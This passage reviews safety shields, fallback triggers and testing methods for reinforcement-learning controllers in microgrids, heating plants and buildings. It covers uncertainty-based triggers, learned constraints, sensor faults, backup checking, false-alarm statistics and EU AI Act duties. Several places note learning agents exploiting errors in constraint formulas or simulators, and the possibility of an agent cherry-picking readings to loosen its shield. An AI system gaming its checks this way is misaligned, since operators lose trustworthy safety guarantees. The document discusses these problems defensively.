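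Here σ also includes aleatoric uncertainty, as it should, because a gust of wind can push the battery below its limit however much data the agent has from the site. As data accumulate, only the epistemic part shrinks, and the shield gradually allows the agent a wider range of actions.

A risk of one in 100,000 per 15-minute step could add up to 35% over a year. Reducing that yearly risk to 1% takes a z of about 5.0, which widens the margin by only a sixth. But the calculation assumes that prediction errors are normally distributed, which is very hard to check at five standard deviations. The paper's tests found significant skewness in the later steps of its obstacle-avoidance simulations.

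The advantage of a formula is speed. Estimating such a small risk by random simulation would take about 460,000 runs per decision, according to the formula the paper quotes. (The paper gives 46,000, which matches a risk ten times larger.)

The safety proof also requires the Gaussian process to be well calibrated, so that its errors are as small as σ implies. This wasn't yet true early in training, and there were some violations. At the end of training there were none in any of the ten benchmark tasks, which included balancing a pole and steering around obstacles but nothing from energy. In the hardest task, a hopping robot with eleven state variables, the shield intervened at every step. The backup was always in control and kept the robot upright, so the lack of violations is not evidence about the agent's own behavior. Because the shield's verified safe region was small, uncertainty left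 the agent no room to act.

### Predicted risk and uncertainty together

A trigger that uses only epistemic uncertainty can miss bad actions that are familiar from training. For example, an agent that has drained its battery thousands of times in training may predict the outcome with low uncertainty, so the trigger would not stop it from draining the battery again. A trigger that uses only predicted risk can fail in unfamiliar conditions, where the prediction may be wrong.

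The best direct comparison comes from robotics. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained a robot arm to plug in a USB connector, and two simulated arms to pull a block out of a stack and to fit a nut onto a peg. Their safety critic estimates both the risk of a future violation and how much evidence supports that estimate. A recovery policy, trained beforehand on human demonstrations, takes over if

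risk ≥ τ₁  or  epistemic uncertainty ≥ τ₂

Across the three tasks, this combined trigger led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. The reduction relative to risk alone was 53% for the USB connector but only 14% for the nut. On the real robot, unsafe events fell from 32 to 15 per three-hour training session, and the final success rate rose from 66% to 83%, so the extra caution didn't impair learning. These are averages of three sessions per method, and 15 unsafe events are still far too many for equipment with hard constraints. Shithil and Liu state that the method gives no formal guarantee, since both the critic and the recovery policy are learned.

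Both thresholds were set once, using 50 successful and 50 failed runs. Changing them by 20% moved the success rate by less than 9%, which is reassuring when thresholds must be chosen from limited data.

Their critic needs only one pass through one network. On the real robot, it took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with 4.2 for dropout and 8.2 for an ensemble. The difference doesn't matter at a site that acts every fifteen minutes, but Damare and colleagues' inverter acts every 3.2 milliseconds, so a warning from an ensemble that slow would arrive more than two control periods late.

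An energy site often doesn't need a learned model for the risk half of this trigger, because the heat-balance check or a simulation of the backup already covers known dangers. An uncertainty score can be added as a second test, and the shield then blocks any action that fails either one. False alarms from both tests therefore block the agent, so an engineer has to calibrate the two thresholds together.

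## What if the shield's model, sensors or backup are wrong?

The guarantees described so far depend on assumptions about the plant. The heat-balance check needs formulas that predict the heat correctly, model predictive shielding needs a perfect model, and every shield needs accurate measurements and a backup that works. Equipment ages and sensors drift, so an assumption that holds on the first day may fail later.

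### Constraints that the shield relearns

In their 2023 experiment, Ceusters and colleagues used simple formulas to predict the heat from each set-point, with straight lines for the boiler and the combined unit and curves for the heat pump and the heat store. On average, the heat-pump formula was wrong by 36 kW and the heat-store formula by 40 kW.

Their method GreyOptLayerPolicy adds a learned correction to these two formulas:

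constraint = known formula + learned correction

Each correction is a small neural network that predicts from the set-point and recent measurements, such as the heat produced in the previous step. Otherwise the method works like OptLayerPolicy. It refits the networks on data from the running plant, weekly in the first month and every four weeks after that. Over the first two simulated years, the average errors fell to about 11 kW for the heat pump and 21 kW for the store.

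Better formulas lowered the costs but didn't improve the heat balance. After ten years, the agent's loss was 1.6% smaller than with OptLayerPolicy, while the heat mismatch was 6.5% of demand instead of 6.2%. Ceusters and colleagues attribute the smaller loss to fewer mistaken rejections. Crude formulas reject more safe actions, they argue, and the penalties make the agent overcautious. The method needed about seven months to overtake OptLayerPolicy, and each simulated step took 1.9 seconds on average instead of 0.26.

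The solver enforces the constraint as a hard one at every step, but the constraint is an estimate, so on the plant it holds only to within the estimate's error. An average error of 11 kW does not limit how large a single error can be. The agent makes this worse because it learns to exploit errors in the formulas. The next refit should correct an error, but that may be four weeks away.

To guarantee that a constraint always holds on the real plant, the designer needs a bound on the largest error and subtracts it from the tolerance. At a demand of 1.2 MW, the tolerance is 0.18 MW. If the formulas together could be wrong by up to 0.05 MW, the shield should enforce 0.13 MW. Ceusters and colleagues suggested lowering the tolerance in 2022. However, a lower tolerance makes the shield reject more good proposals.

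Voltage shields can also fail if their model is wrong. *Safe Bottom-Up Flexibility Provision from Distributed Energy Resources* (2025) trains a model to predict the voltage at every node without a map of the network, then adjusts the agents' actions by projection until the predicted voltages are within limits. *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026) instead uses a learned classifier with a wide safety margin to judge the combined action of several agents and choose between their policy and a backup.

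### Proofs with unknown parameters

A shield can also learn about the plant while keeping its safety proof. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove safety once for every possible value of a bound, and the shield then tightens the bound as data arrive.

Take the islanded microgrid, and suppose its load is constant but unknown, and at most 60 kW. If L is any upper bound on the load, the backup can start the generator in time from

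20 + 0.25 × L kWh

With L = 60 kW, the battery must hold at least 35 kWh. When meter readings justify a lower L, the threshold drops and the proof still applies.

The readings are noisy, so the bound needs a margin. For n independent readings with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ,

L = average reading + zσ/√n

For a one-in-a-million chance that L is too low, z is 4.75. Suppose σ is 4 kW and the readings average 40 kW. With one reading, L is 59 kW, which hardly helps. With 25, L is 43.8 kW and the threshold falls to 31 kWh.

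Each update uses part of a *safety budget*, the total probability of failure that the engineer accepts. Once the budget runs out, the bounds stop changing. The agent can learn when to use the budget, but it must not select readings based on their values, and no reading may count in more than one control step. Otherwise the agent could keep only the readings that would loosen the shield.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on simulated trains, a robot and an aircraft. The table shows average returns after training.

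| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varying, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Neither shield allowed any crashes, while the unshielded agents crashed between about 100 and 1,000 times in training. The adaptive shield recovered much of the performance that the fixed one lost, and it added at most 15% to the running time. The main drawback is the need for expert work. Of the 32 statements that needed a proof, software could handle 27 with little or no help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour.

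In the microgrid example, the bound on the load can only tighten, so the method fails if the load changes. If the owner adds chargers and the load rises to 55 kW, the shield will still use the 43.8 kW bound, and a battery at 31 kWh will drop to about 17 kWh before the generator is running. One of the train models avoids this problem by loosening its bound on the track's slope as the train moves away from where the slope was measured. A shield could similarly loosen a bound over time, provided someone knows how fast the plant can change.

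*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates a probabilistic shield while the agent learns. It too assumes that the environment doesn't change and that its states and possible transitions are known, so it learns only their probabilities.

### Margins for disturbances

Model predictive shielding simulates the backup once, which is enough only if the plant always responds in the same way. Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, add a margin for random disturbances:

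1. Plan the backup's path without disturbances.
2. Simulate the backup many times with random disturbances, and record how far it strays from the plan at each step.
3. Tighten the limits at each step by that amount. Accept the agent's action only if the planned path stays within the tightened limits and ends safely inside the invariant set.

Suppose voltage must stay below 1.05 times its nominal value, and the simulations give these results:

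| Step | Largest upward deviation | Tightened limit | Planned voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 1.046 | 1.044 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 1.043 | 1.045 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 1.041 | 1.038 |

The plan never reaches 1.05, but at step 2 it is above the tightened limit, so the shield refuses the agent's action.

The number of simulations determines how far to trust the margin. Li and Bastani used 1,500, so by the ranking argument behind conformal thresholds, the next run has a 1 in 1,501 chance of deviating further upwards than all of them at a given step. If a plant acted every fifteen minutes and its plan was always at the tightened limit, that would mean about 23 breaches a year. Most plans would leave more room below the limit, but a cost-cutting agent tends to use that room.

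The theorem guarantees only that, from a recoverable state, the next state is very likely to be recoverable too. Over an unlimited period, a disturbance large enough to make the state unrecoverable may eventually occur. Li and Bastani also found it too slow to run new simulations before every action, so they computed the margins once, from one starting state, and reused them. The theorem doesn't apply to margins reused this way.

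The shield still kept a simulated cart-pole and two simulated vehicles safe in every test, while the version without margins was only slightly safer than no shield. In the hardest task, the margins made the agent about 20% less likely to reach its goal.

### Wrong measurements

A margin for random disturbances doesn't cover a sensor that is always wrong in the same direction. Suppose the microgrid's battery meter reads 6 kWh too high. The battery holds 34 kWh, the meter shows 40, and the shield lets the agent leave the generator off. Fifteen minutes later the meter shows 30 kWh and the shield starts the generator. By the time it is running, the meter shows 20 kWh, exactly at the limit, so the log contains no violation even though the battery holds only 14 kWh. Comparing the agent, the shield and the backup would not reveal the error, because all three use the same meter.

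The shield needs a second source of information, such as a power meter on the battery's cable. Discharging at 40 kW for 15 minutes should lower the charge by 10 kWh, so comparing the two meters would catch a charge meter that sticks or jumps. It would not catch the constant error in the example, because the differences between readings are still right. To find that error, the operator needs a second charge sensor or an occasional full charge as a reference point. When two sources disagree, the shield can use the lower charge, though this will cause some unnecessary generator starts.

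The same checks help against manipulated data if the second measurement reaches the shield by a separate route. When Damare and colleagues gave the agent misleading inputs, their shield protected the microgrid's voltage, but this isn't evidence that a shield works when its own inputs are false.

If engineers know the largest possible sensor error, they can add it to the safety margin. A 6 kWh error would raise the battery threshold from 30 to 36 kWh. For random noise, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* requires the backup to be able to recover with high probability despite disturbances and measurement errors.

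Ceusters and colleagues left faulty measurements to future work. Such faults matter even more when the shield relearns its constraints, because the shield would learn to overestimate the heat if its heat meter read too high. A cap on the size of the learned correction would limit this error.

If the measurements fail completely, the operator has to stop the agent or let it run without a shield. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that agents trained with a shield caused more violations without one than conventionally trained agents did, which is a reason to stop the agent. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), gradually removing the shield during training led to far fewer violations than training without a shield, but did not eliminate them.

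### Testing the published backup rule

When demand is between 1.0 and 1.2 MW, the priority rule at the example site assigns the boiler less than its 0.2 MW minimum. As the SafeFallback example showed, the resulting error at 1.1 MW is within the 15% tolerance.

Neighbouring demands are less forgiving:

| Demand | Boiler set-point | If the boiler stays off | If it runs at its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
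| 1.02 MW | 0.02 MW | 2% too little | 18% too much |
| 1.10 MW | 0.10 MW | 9% too little | 9% too much |
| 1.19 MW | 0.19 MW | 16% too little | 1% too much |

A boiler that always stays off below its minimum breaks the tolerance when demand is 1.19 MW, and one that always runs at its minimum breaks it at 1.02 MW. Testing only 1.1 MW would miss both failures. Both can be fixed by running the boiler at 0.2 MW whenever demand is between 1.0 and 1.2 MW and letting the combined unit supply the rest. At 1.1 MW, the combined unit would then produce 0.9 MW and the total would match demand exactly.

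The rule also fails at very low demand. When demand is 0.1 MW, the boiler can produce either twice the heat needed or none, and the rule doesn't use the heat store, which could take the surplus. The rule's total mismatch in the simulated test week was only 6.3%, so these failures evidently did little harm.

A broken machine would be more serious. If the combined unit fails when demand is 1.2 MW, the rule still assigns it 1.0 MW, and the site gets only the 0.2 MW from the boiler. Before relying on a backup, an engineer should test its actions with the shield's check at every level of demand and with each machine out of service.

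### Checking the backup at run time

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools of thought on backups. One verifies the backup thoroughly beforehand. The other assumes nothing about it and checks its plans during operation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second approach. At each step:

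1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The backup proposes a sequence of commands that begins with that action.
3. A checker tests whether the whole sequence is safe, including repeating its last command forever.
4. If it is safe, the checker stores the sequence and the plant carries out the first command. Otherwise the plant carries out the next command from the last sequence that passed.

Suppose the microgrid's battery holds 40 kWh and the generator is off. The agent proposes waiting, and the backup adds "start the generator, then keep it running." The charge would fall to 30 and then 20 kWh, so the checker accepts the sequence. Fifteen minutes later the agent proposes waiting again, and a software fault makes the backup return "wait, wait, start." That would take the charge to 10 kWh or lower, so the checker rejects it and uses the stored command to start the generator. The same happens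 if the backup crashes or the check takes too long.

The system is safe even if the agent and the backup are both faulty, provided it starts with a safe sequence and the checker and its model are correct. This safety may not last forever if it depends on a diesel generator, which stops when the fuel runs out.

Mehmood and colleagues tested this on simulated aircraft. Their backup used neural networks designed for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft and no checker, two of them came within 175 feet of each other. With the checker, the closest distance was 1,602 feet, and the required minimum was 1,500. In a test with 12 robots, the checker rejected ten sequences and there were no collisions.

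The stored sequence is fixed, so it can't respond to an unexpected rise in demand. The checker can allow for disturbances by tracking every state they might lead to, but the set of possible states grows with each step, so the checker rejects more sequences. The calculation took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots.

Another remedy is to have more than one backup. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes a system that can switch among several trusted controllers, each able to recover from different states. This enlarges the region where the agent may operate.

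### Delayed measurements

A measurement can be accurate but out of date. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) describes shields that use the last known state and the actions sent since then to work out every state the plant could be in now. They allow an action only if it is safe in all of those states.

Suppose the microgrid's load can be anything up to 60 kW. If an up-to-date reading shows 50 kWh of stored energy, the generator can stay off for another 15 minutes, because customers will use at most 15 kWh and the remaining 35 kWh is enough to start it. If the reading is 15 minutes old, customers may already have used another 15 kWh, so the reading must be at least 65 kWh for the generator to stay off.

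In a driving simulator, these shields prevented every collision in the scenarios tested. As the delay increased, they braked earlier and for longer. Computing the shield for a pedestrian crossing took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a 1.5-second delay.

### Rapid switching

The delayed shields also switched on and off several times in one run, because they prepared for a worst case that often didn't happen. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) warns, based on laboratory work with a pendulum on a cart, that such switching can wear out equipment and make a plant unstable. Even two controllers that are each stable alone can make a system unstable if control passes between them too quickly.

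*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes a *dwell time*, a minimum period that the backup stays in control so that the plant can settle. The delay must apply only to returning control to the agent, because the backup must be able to take over at any moment. With a one-hour dwell time and five interventions a day, the backup would be in control for about a fifth of the time.

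A separate, stricter threshold for returning control to the agent also reduces switching, but it can be too strict. In one test, a pendulum swung for 200 seconds without reaching the region where the second controller could take over.

### Jumps at handover

Even a single switch from the agent to a backup PID controller can abruptly change the plant's output. The controller's integral term, which accumulates past error, goes out of date while the agent is in control. If the agent has been running the boiler at 1.2 MW and the integral term corresponds to 0.6 MW, the output halves at handover.

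One solution is for the controller to calculate only the change in output:

change = Kₚ × (present error − previous error) + Kᵢ × present error

where Kₚ and Kᵢ are fixed gains. The controller adds this change to the boiler's actual 1.2 MW, so its output starts from there. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) demonstrates smooth switching of this kind between two controllers that share one running total. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) sets the incoming controller's memory from recorded signals instead, and notes that other methods for smooth switching usually need a precise model of the plant.

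The shield can also mix the two controllers' actions:

action = (1 − φ) × agent's action + φ × backup's action

*Risk-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Control of Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) raises φ only as far as safety requires. In the earlier heating example, the agent proposed 1.0 MW of heat, the priority rule supplied 1.2 MW and the check required at least 1.02 MW, so φ = 0.1 would be enough. But that mixture would set the boiler to 0.02 MW, which is below its minimum output. Mixing therefore suits equipment that can run at any level, such as batteries and inverters, better than machines with a minimum output.

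### When no action is safe

An unexpectedly large disturbance or a corrected sensor reading can leave the shield with no action that passes its check. A projection method then has no solution to return, but the plant still needs a command. Feng and colleagues require a proof that at least one action is always available, but the proof covers only states that satisfy the shield's assumptions. Cano Córdoba and colleagues occasionally encountered states with no permitted action because their model rounded positions and speeds, although no violation followed.

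*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) samples several actions in this situation and picks the one whose predicted result is farthest from the hazards. It guarantees a limit on the average rate of violations, so the safety constraint is soft.

The designer can reserve emergency actions that the agent cannot use. In the microgrid, for example, disconnecting half the load would still save a battery at 25 kWh. If no such action exists, the designer has to decide in advance which limit to break first. Some voltage and line limits are natural candidates because they can be violated briefly. Fuses, relays and safety valves should still work independently of the shield's software.

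## How should a fallback trigger be tested?

A simulation of ordinary days would miss most of the faults described so far, because the sensors read correctly, the backup never crashes and few states are dangerous, so a test plan has to create the rare cases on purpose. The tester should also set the measures, comparisons and pass marks before the first run, so that nobody can pick flattering ones afterwards.

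### What to measure

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Breaches | Separate events per year, and how long each lasts |
| Severity | Largest excess over the limit, and excess multiplied by time |
| Missed triggers | Share of dangerous events in which the backup took over too late or not at all |
| False triggers | Share of harmless steps in which the backup took over |
| Intervention rate | Share of all steps in which the shield overrode the agent |
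| Cost | Energy bill and equipment wear |
| Switches | Handovers per day, in both directions |
| Recovery time | Time from takeover until the plant is back within normal limits |
| Computing time | Median, 99th percentile and worst case |

Judging severity requires both figures. A room that is 0.1 °C too cold for ten hours and one that is 4 °C too cold for 15 minutes both add up to one degree-hour, but only the second is likely to bring complaints.

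Missed and false triggers are harder to count, because the tester has to establish what would have happened otherwise. In a simulator, the tester can copy the plant's state just before a takeover and let the agent continue from the copy. If the plant then breaks a limit, the takeover was necessary. If weather or demand is random, the tester has to repeat the run many times to estimate the probability of a breach. For missed triggers, the tester works back from each breach to the last moment when the backup could have prevented it. In the islanded microgrid, with the generator off, that moment comes when the battery holds 30 kWh. A takeover at 28 kWh is too late and counts as a miss, even though the trigger fired.

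In robotics, *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses the share of missed collisions as its main safety figure. It also reports how often the fallback runs, because a robot that constantly stops would otherwise look ideal. The results also show why a miss rate needs a false-alarm rate beside it. Zhong, Liu and Wang report setting every detector's threshold to catch 90% of collisions in validation data, but the miss rates in their table run from 14% for their own system to 88% for a random detector. A random detector that catches 90% of collisions must flag about 90% of all cases, so it should miss only about 10%. The detectors can't all have been equally cautious, and the false-alarm rates would have shown how much they differed.

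### Which component deserves the credit?

A shielded agent combines an agent, a trigger and a backup, and a good overall result could come from any of them. Five controllers, run on the same days with the same random events, help to separate their effects:

| Controller | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Backup alone | What the plant achieves without learning |
| Trained agent alone, in simulation | How much danger there is for the shield to remove |
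| Random agent with shield | How much the shield and backup achieve with a useless agent |
| Trained agent with shield | What the complete system achieves |
| Well-tuned rule | Whether learning was worth the trouble |

The difference in score between a trained agent and a random agent behind the same shield measures how much learning contributed. This difference can be small, as in SafeFallback, where the random agent already scored 94.6%. To test the trigger, the tester can add a version that hands control to the fallback as often as the real trigger but at random times, as in the random baseline for Zhang's trigger.

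Zhong and colleagues tested a robot system in which a learned model ranks several candidate actions and a fixed shield removes the unsafe ones. They ran each version for 600 simulated episodes. Random choice behind the shield led to collisions in 7% of episodes, against 9% for the learned ranking without a shield. Judging by collisions alone would favor the random version, even though it completed only 31% of its tasks and got stuck in 22%.

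The full system's task completion rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of the shield without the ranking, and 3 points higher than that of the ranking without the shield. With 600 episodes per version, chance typically shifts such a difference by almost 3 points, so only the 7-point difference is convincing. Reliably detecting a true 3-point difference would take roughly 4,000 episodes per version.

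### How much can an agent gain over a good rule?

The backup and the well-tuned rule are often different controllers. The priority rule at the multi-energy site ignores prices and the battery, and an engineer could write a better one, so the SafeFallback agent's 5.5% saving relative to it may partly reflect a weak rule.

Zhao, Gammulle and Fernando (2026) measured this effect in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* They simulated four cooling problems for an office in Brisbane and compared each agent with tuned rules. For three of the problems, they also computed a near-optimal reference. For problems where one hour hardly affects the next, they simulated every candidate action in each hour and kept the cheapest. For the problem with a storage tank, they planned the whole week with perfect knowledge of load and weather.

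The table gives savings compared with a fixed set-point, except in the last row, where the comparison is with no storage. The savings are in cost for the first and last problems and in energy for the other two.

| Problem | Best rule | Agent | Near-optimal reference | Room above the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the building before peak prices | 12.0% | 5.6% | not computed | – |
| Chillers and cooling-tower water | 1.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 1.3% |
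| Chilled-water temperature | 0% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Chilled-water storage | 6.3% | 7.8% | 17.4% | 11.1% |

In the two middle problems, the agent matched the reference, but the reference was only 0.2 to 1.3% better than a good rule. For the chilled-water temperature, the best rule was to keep the set-point fixed. Two common rules that raise the temperature when less cooling is needed used slightly more energy, because the extra pump and fan power exceeded the savings at the chiller.

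Storage left much more room for savings. The agent learned to charge the tank around midday, when solar power makes electricity cheap. But it hardly reduced the week's highest power demand, for which the building pays a separate charge. Its peak was 275 kW, compared with 209 kW under the best rule, and the difference cost about 300 Australian dollars that week. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent couldn't connect its earlier decisions with a charge that depends on a single hour. A second agent, trained in the same way from a different random start, saved only 4.0%, less than the best rule. Building operators therefore can't count on such an agent to beat the rule, even where large savings are possible.

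The study covers one building, one climate and one short test period per problem, and it assumes perfect forecasts. The differences in the middle rows are no larger than the simulation's errors, so the ranking there is unreliable, but the conclusion that little was left to gain seems sound. Such a small margin must also offset the losses from the shield, and every false alarm reduces it further. Zhao and colleagues recommend computing the available margin before training an agent, which takes minutes for problems without storage.

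### Rare dangers and false alarms

Suppose 0.1% of the 35,040 quarter-hours in a year are dangerous. Suppose also that a trigger detects 95% of the dangerous ones and raises a false alarm in 5% of the others.

dangerous steps: 0.001 × 35,040 ≈ 35, of which the trigger catches about 33
harmless steps: about 35,005, of which it flags 0.05 × 35,005 ≈ 1,750

The trigger is right in 95% of steps, but only one in 54 of its alarms is real. A trigger that never fired would be right in 99.9% of steps, so overall accuracy is a useless measure here. To raise no more false alarms than true ones, the trigger would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%.

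Whether 1,750 false alarms matter depends on what each one triggers. If each hands control to a competent backup for 15 minutes, the backup runs for an extra 5% of the year, and an agent that saves 5.5% still saves about 5.2%. If each starts a one-hour dwell time and the alarms are scattered, the backup runs for a fifth of the year and the saving drops to 4.4%. If each calls an operator, the operator gets nearly five false alarms a day and a real one about every eleven days, and may well stop responding.

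Waiting for two alarms in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.25%, or about 90 a year, if errors at successive steps were independent. But errors in successive quarter-hours tend to occur together, so the actual rate would probably be higher. The wait can also be dangerous, and in the microgrid it uses up 10 kWh.

### What a clean record proves

If the true chance of a breach is p per episode, the chance of seeing none in 500 independent episodes is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. At p = 0.6% that is

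0.994⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a system completes 500 test episodes without breaking a limit, we can be 95% confident that it breaks one in less than about 0.6% of episodes. A system with a 0.6% breach rate would still pass this test about one time in twenty. For n episodes without a breach, the upper bound is roughly 3/n. If each episode is one day, 0.6% means about two breaches a year. Establishing a rate below one breach in ten years, with the same confidence, would take about 11,000 days of testing without a breach.

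Akter and Nazaripouya reported 50 days without a breach for their voltage agent. By the same formula, that result is compatible with a breach on almost 6% of days. A single breach in 500 episodes raises the upper limit from 0.6% to about 0.95%. If the engineer then adjusts the trigger, the count restarts from zero because the earlier episodes tested a different system.

The detection rate is even harder to establish, because only dangerous cases count. A trigger that caught all 35 dangerous quarter-hours in a year could still have a true miss rate of 8%. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 independent cases without a miss. If the 35 quarter-hours came from five cold evenings, there are only five independent cases, and the miss rate could be as high as 45%. Waiting for enough dangerous cases to occur naturally would take too long at most plants, so testers have to generate them in a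 simulator.

### Sweeping the threshold

Testing one threshold doesn't show whether a slightly different one would have been much better. To find out, the tester can run a *threshold sweep*, which repeats the whole simulation at many thresholds. Applying new thresholds to an old log isn't enough, because each takeover changes the states that the plant visits afterwards.

Here are three made-up settings for the plant with 35 dangerous quarter-hours a year:

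| Setting | Detection | False-alarm rate | Missed per year | False alarms per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99% | 20% | 0.35 | 7,000 |
| Middle | 95% | 5% | 1.75 | 1,750 |
| Permissive | 80% | 1% | 7 | 350 |

If a false alarm costs €2 and a missed danger €5,000, the middle setting is the cheapest, at about €12,300 a year compared with €15,800 for the cautious one. If a missed danger costs €50,000, the cautious setting is cheaper than the middle one, at about €31,500 a year compared with €91,000. Under a hard constraint, missed dangers can't be accepted in exchange for fewer false alarms, so none of the three settings would be acceptable without another layer of protection.

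Part of the best setting's lead in a sweep is luck, so its score slightly overstates its performance. The final test therefore needs data that were not used to choose the setting. Zhong and colleagues used 70% of their data for training, 15% for setting thresholds and 15% for the final test. Energy data should be split by whole days or weeks, not by single quarter-hours.

### Conditions the trigger has never met

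The final test should include types of abnormal event that were not used to set the threshold. A tester with data on heatwaves, load surges and price spikes can set the threshold using two of them, test on the third, and repeat until each has been the test case.

The robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, separates two kinds of change that call for different tests. Either the inputs change, as in an unusually cold winter, or the same inputs produce a different result, as when a boiler loses a third of its power. The test set needs both, because a trigger based on unfamiliar inputs can miss the boiler's loss of power.

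### Injecting faults

In *fault injection*, the tester deliberately breaks one part of the system and checks the response. For the islanded microgrid, a first list might be:

| Injected fault | Response to check for |
|---|---|
| Charge meter freezes at 40 kWh | The shield notices the conflict with the power meter and uses the lower estimate |
| Agent sends no command, or an impossible one | The backup acts in the same step |
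| Shield's calculation runs past its time limit | The backup acts without waiting for it |
| Backup software crashes during a takeover | The last checked sequence of commands continues |
| Generator fails to start | The controller disconnects half the load |
| Load jumps from 40 to 55 kW | The battery stays above 20 kWh, or the test records how far it falls |

The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. A generator's failure to start is harmless with 60 kWh in the battery but serious with 30 kWh, so each fault should be tested many times at different charge levels, including while the backup is already in control. Pairs of faults should also be tested, especially where one cause could produce both. For example, a power cut in the control cabinet may disable both the agent and the meter.

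The simulator can also hide a broken trigger. Zhao and colleagues found that their exported plant models didn't update internal thresholds when an input changed. In one run, the chillers stayed off and the standing water heated up beyond the model's valid range. They moved the on/off decisions outside the plant model. A tester should also put the trigger outside the plant model and confirm that it fires on one obviously dangerous input.

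### Testing on the real controller

A *hardware-in-the-loop* test connects the real control computer to a simulated plant that runs in real time. Unlike a simulation on a laptop, it reveals late messages, rounding errors and calculations that take too long. AESIA advises testing on hardware with the same memory, processor and numerical precision as the final installation.

Even the slowest step has to meet the deadline, so the test should measure worst-case computing time and not just the average. OptLayer's steps at the multi-energy site took 0.23 seconds on average but 6.4 seconds at worst. The test should include the states that make the solver slowest, and run the other programs that will share the processor. It should also cut the connection to the agent, since a networked controller will eventually lose it.

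### Running in shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, the agent and the trigger compute their decisions from live plant data, but the old controller stays in charge. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a similar staged introduction of software for buildings. At first the software only monitors, leaving the existing controls and their inner loops unchanged. Later it suggests set-points, which the building's standard control loops apply.

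A few months in shadow mode will show how the trigger handles real sensor noise, missing readings and seasonal changes, and give a first estimate of how often it would fire. That estimate can be badly off because the old controller is still running the plant, so the trigger is never tested in the states the agent's actions would lead to. Suppose the agent proposes discharging the battery at every step while the old controller keeps it half full. Each proposal passes the check because the battery still has enough charge. If the agent were in control, the battery would be nearly empty within hours and the trigger would fire repeatedly.

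Shadow mode tests the data connection, the computing time and the false alarms in states that the old controller visits. It therefore can't establish that the agent is safe or saves money. The next step is to give the agent control within narrow limits, such as battery charge between 40 and 60%, with an operator present, and to widen those limits only after a preset number of independent days.

### Public test environments

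Shared simulators let different groups test on the same simulated system. For buildings, the best known is BOPTEST, a set of detailed building models with standard scores for temperature discomfort, air quality, energy, cost, emissions, peak power and computing time. BOPTEST-Gym connects it to the usual software for learning agents. Zhao and colleagues say the two go a long way towards solving the problem of weak baselines for the buildings they include. CityLearn covers groups of buildings with batteries and adds measures of how smooth their combined demand is.

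Grid2Op, developed around the French grid operator RTE, simulates transmission networks in which an agent can switch connections and adjust generators. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects, and the episode ends if the network collapses. Grid2Op can also include an opponent that disconnects lines, so it suits fault injection. PowerZooJax, which Pan and colleagues used for their generator-scheduling agent, covers a wider range of power problems and scores safety separately from financial performance.

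The standard BOPTEST scores don't include missed triggers, false triggers or handovers, so a tester has to log those separately. An agent can also score well by exploiting a mistake in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues report that their agents quickly found any source of physically impossible free cooling in the models. The group caught these errors by listing each controller's undelivered cooling and highest supply temperature. A sudden large saving with no interventions is a reason to check the simulator.

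### What EU law asks of a backup

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal statement about backups for AI. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Providers may do this through redundancy, such as "backup or fail-safe plans", but backups are not mandatory. The explanatory recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes a mechanism very close to a fallback trigger, which safely interrupts operation when there are anomalies or when the system leaves predetermined boundaries.

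The article also requires providers to declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning in service, providers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. The article sets no maximum rate of missed dangers or false alarms, so providers have to choose and defend their own limits.

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which under Annex III of the Act include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 narrows the term "safety component" (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It excludes systems used solely to optimise performance where safety isn't involved, but covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that only reduces an electricity bill is probably not high-risk, whereas one that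 could leave a hospital without heat may be, even if its purpose is to save money.

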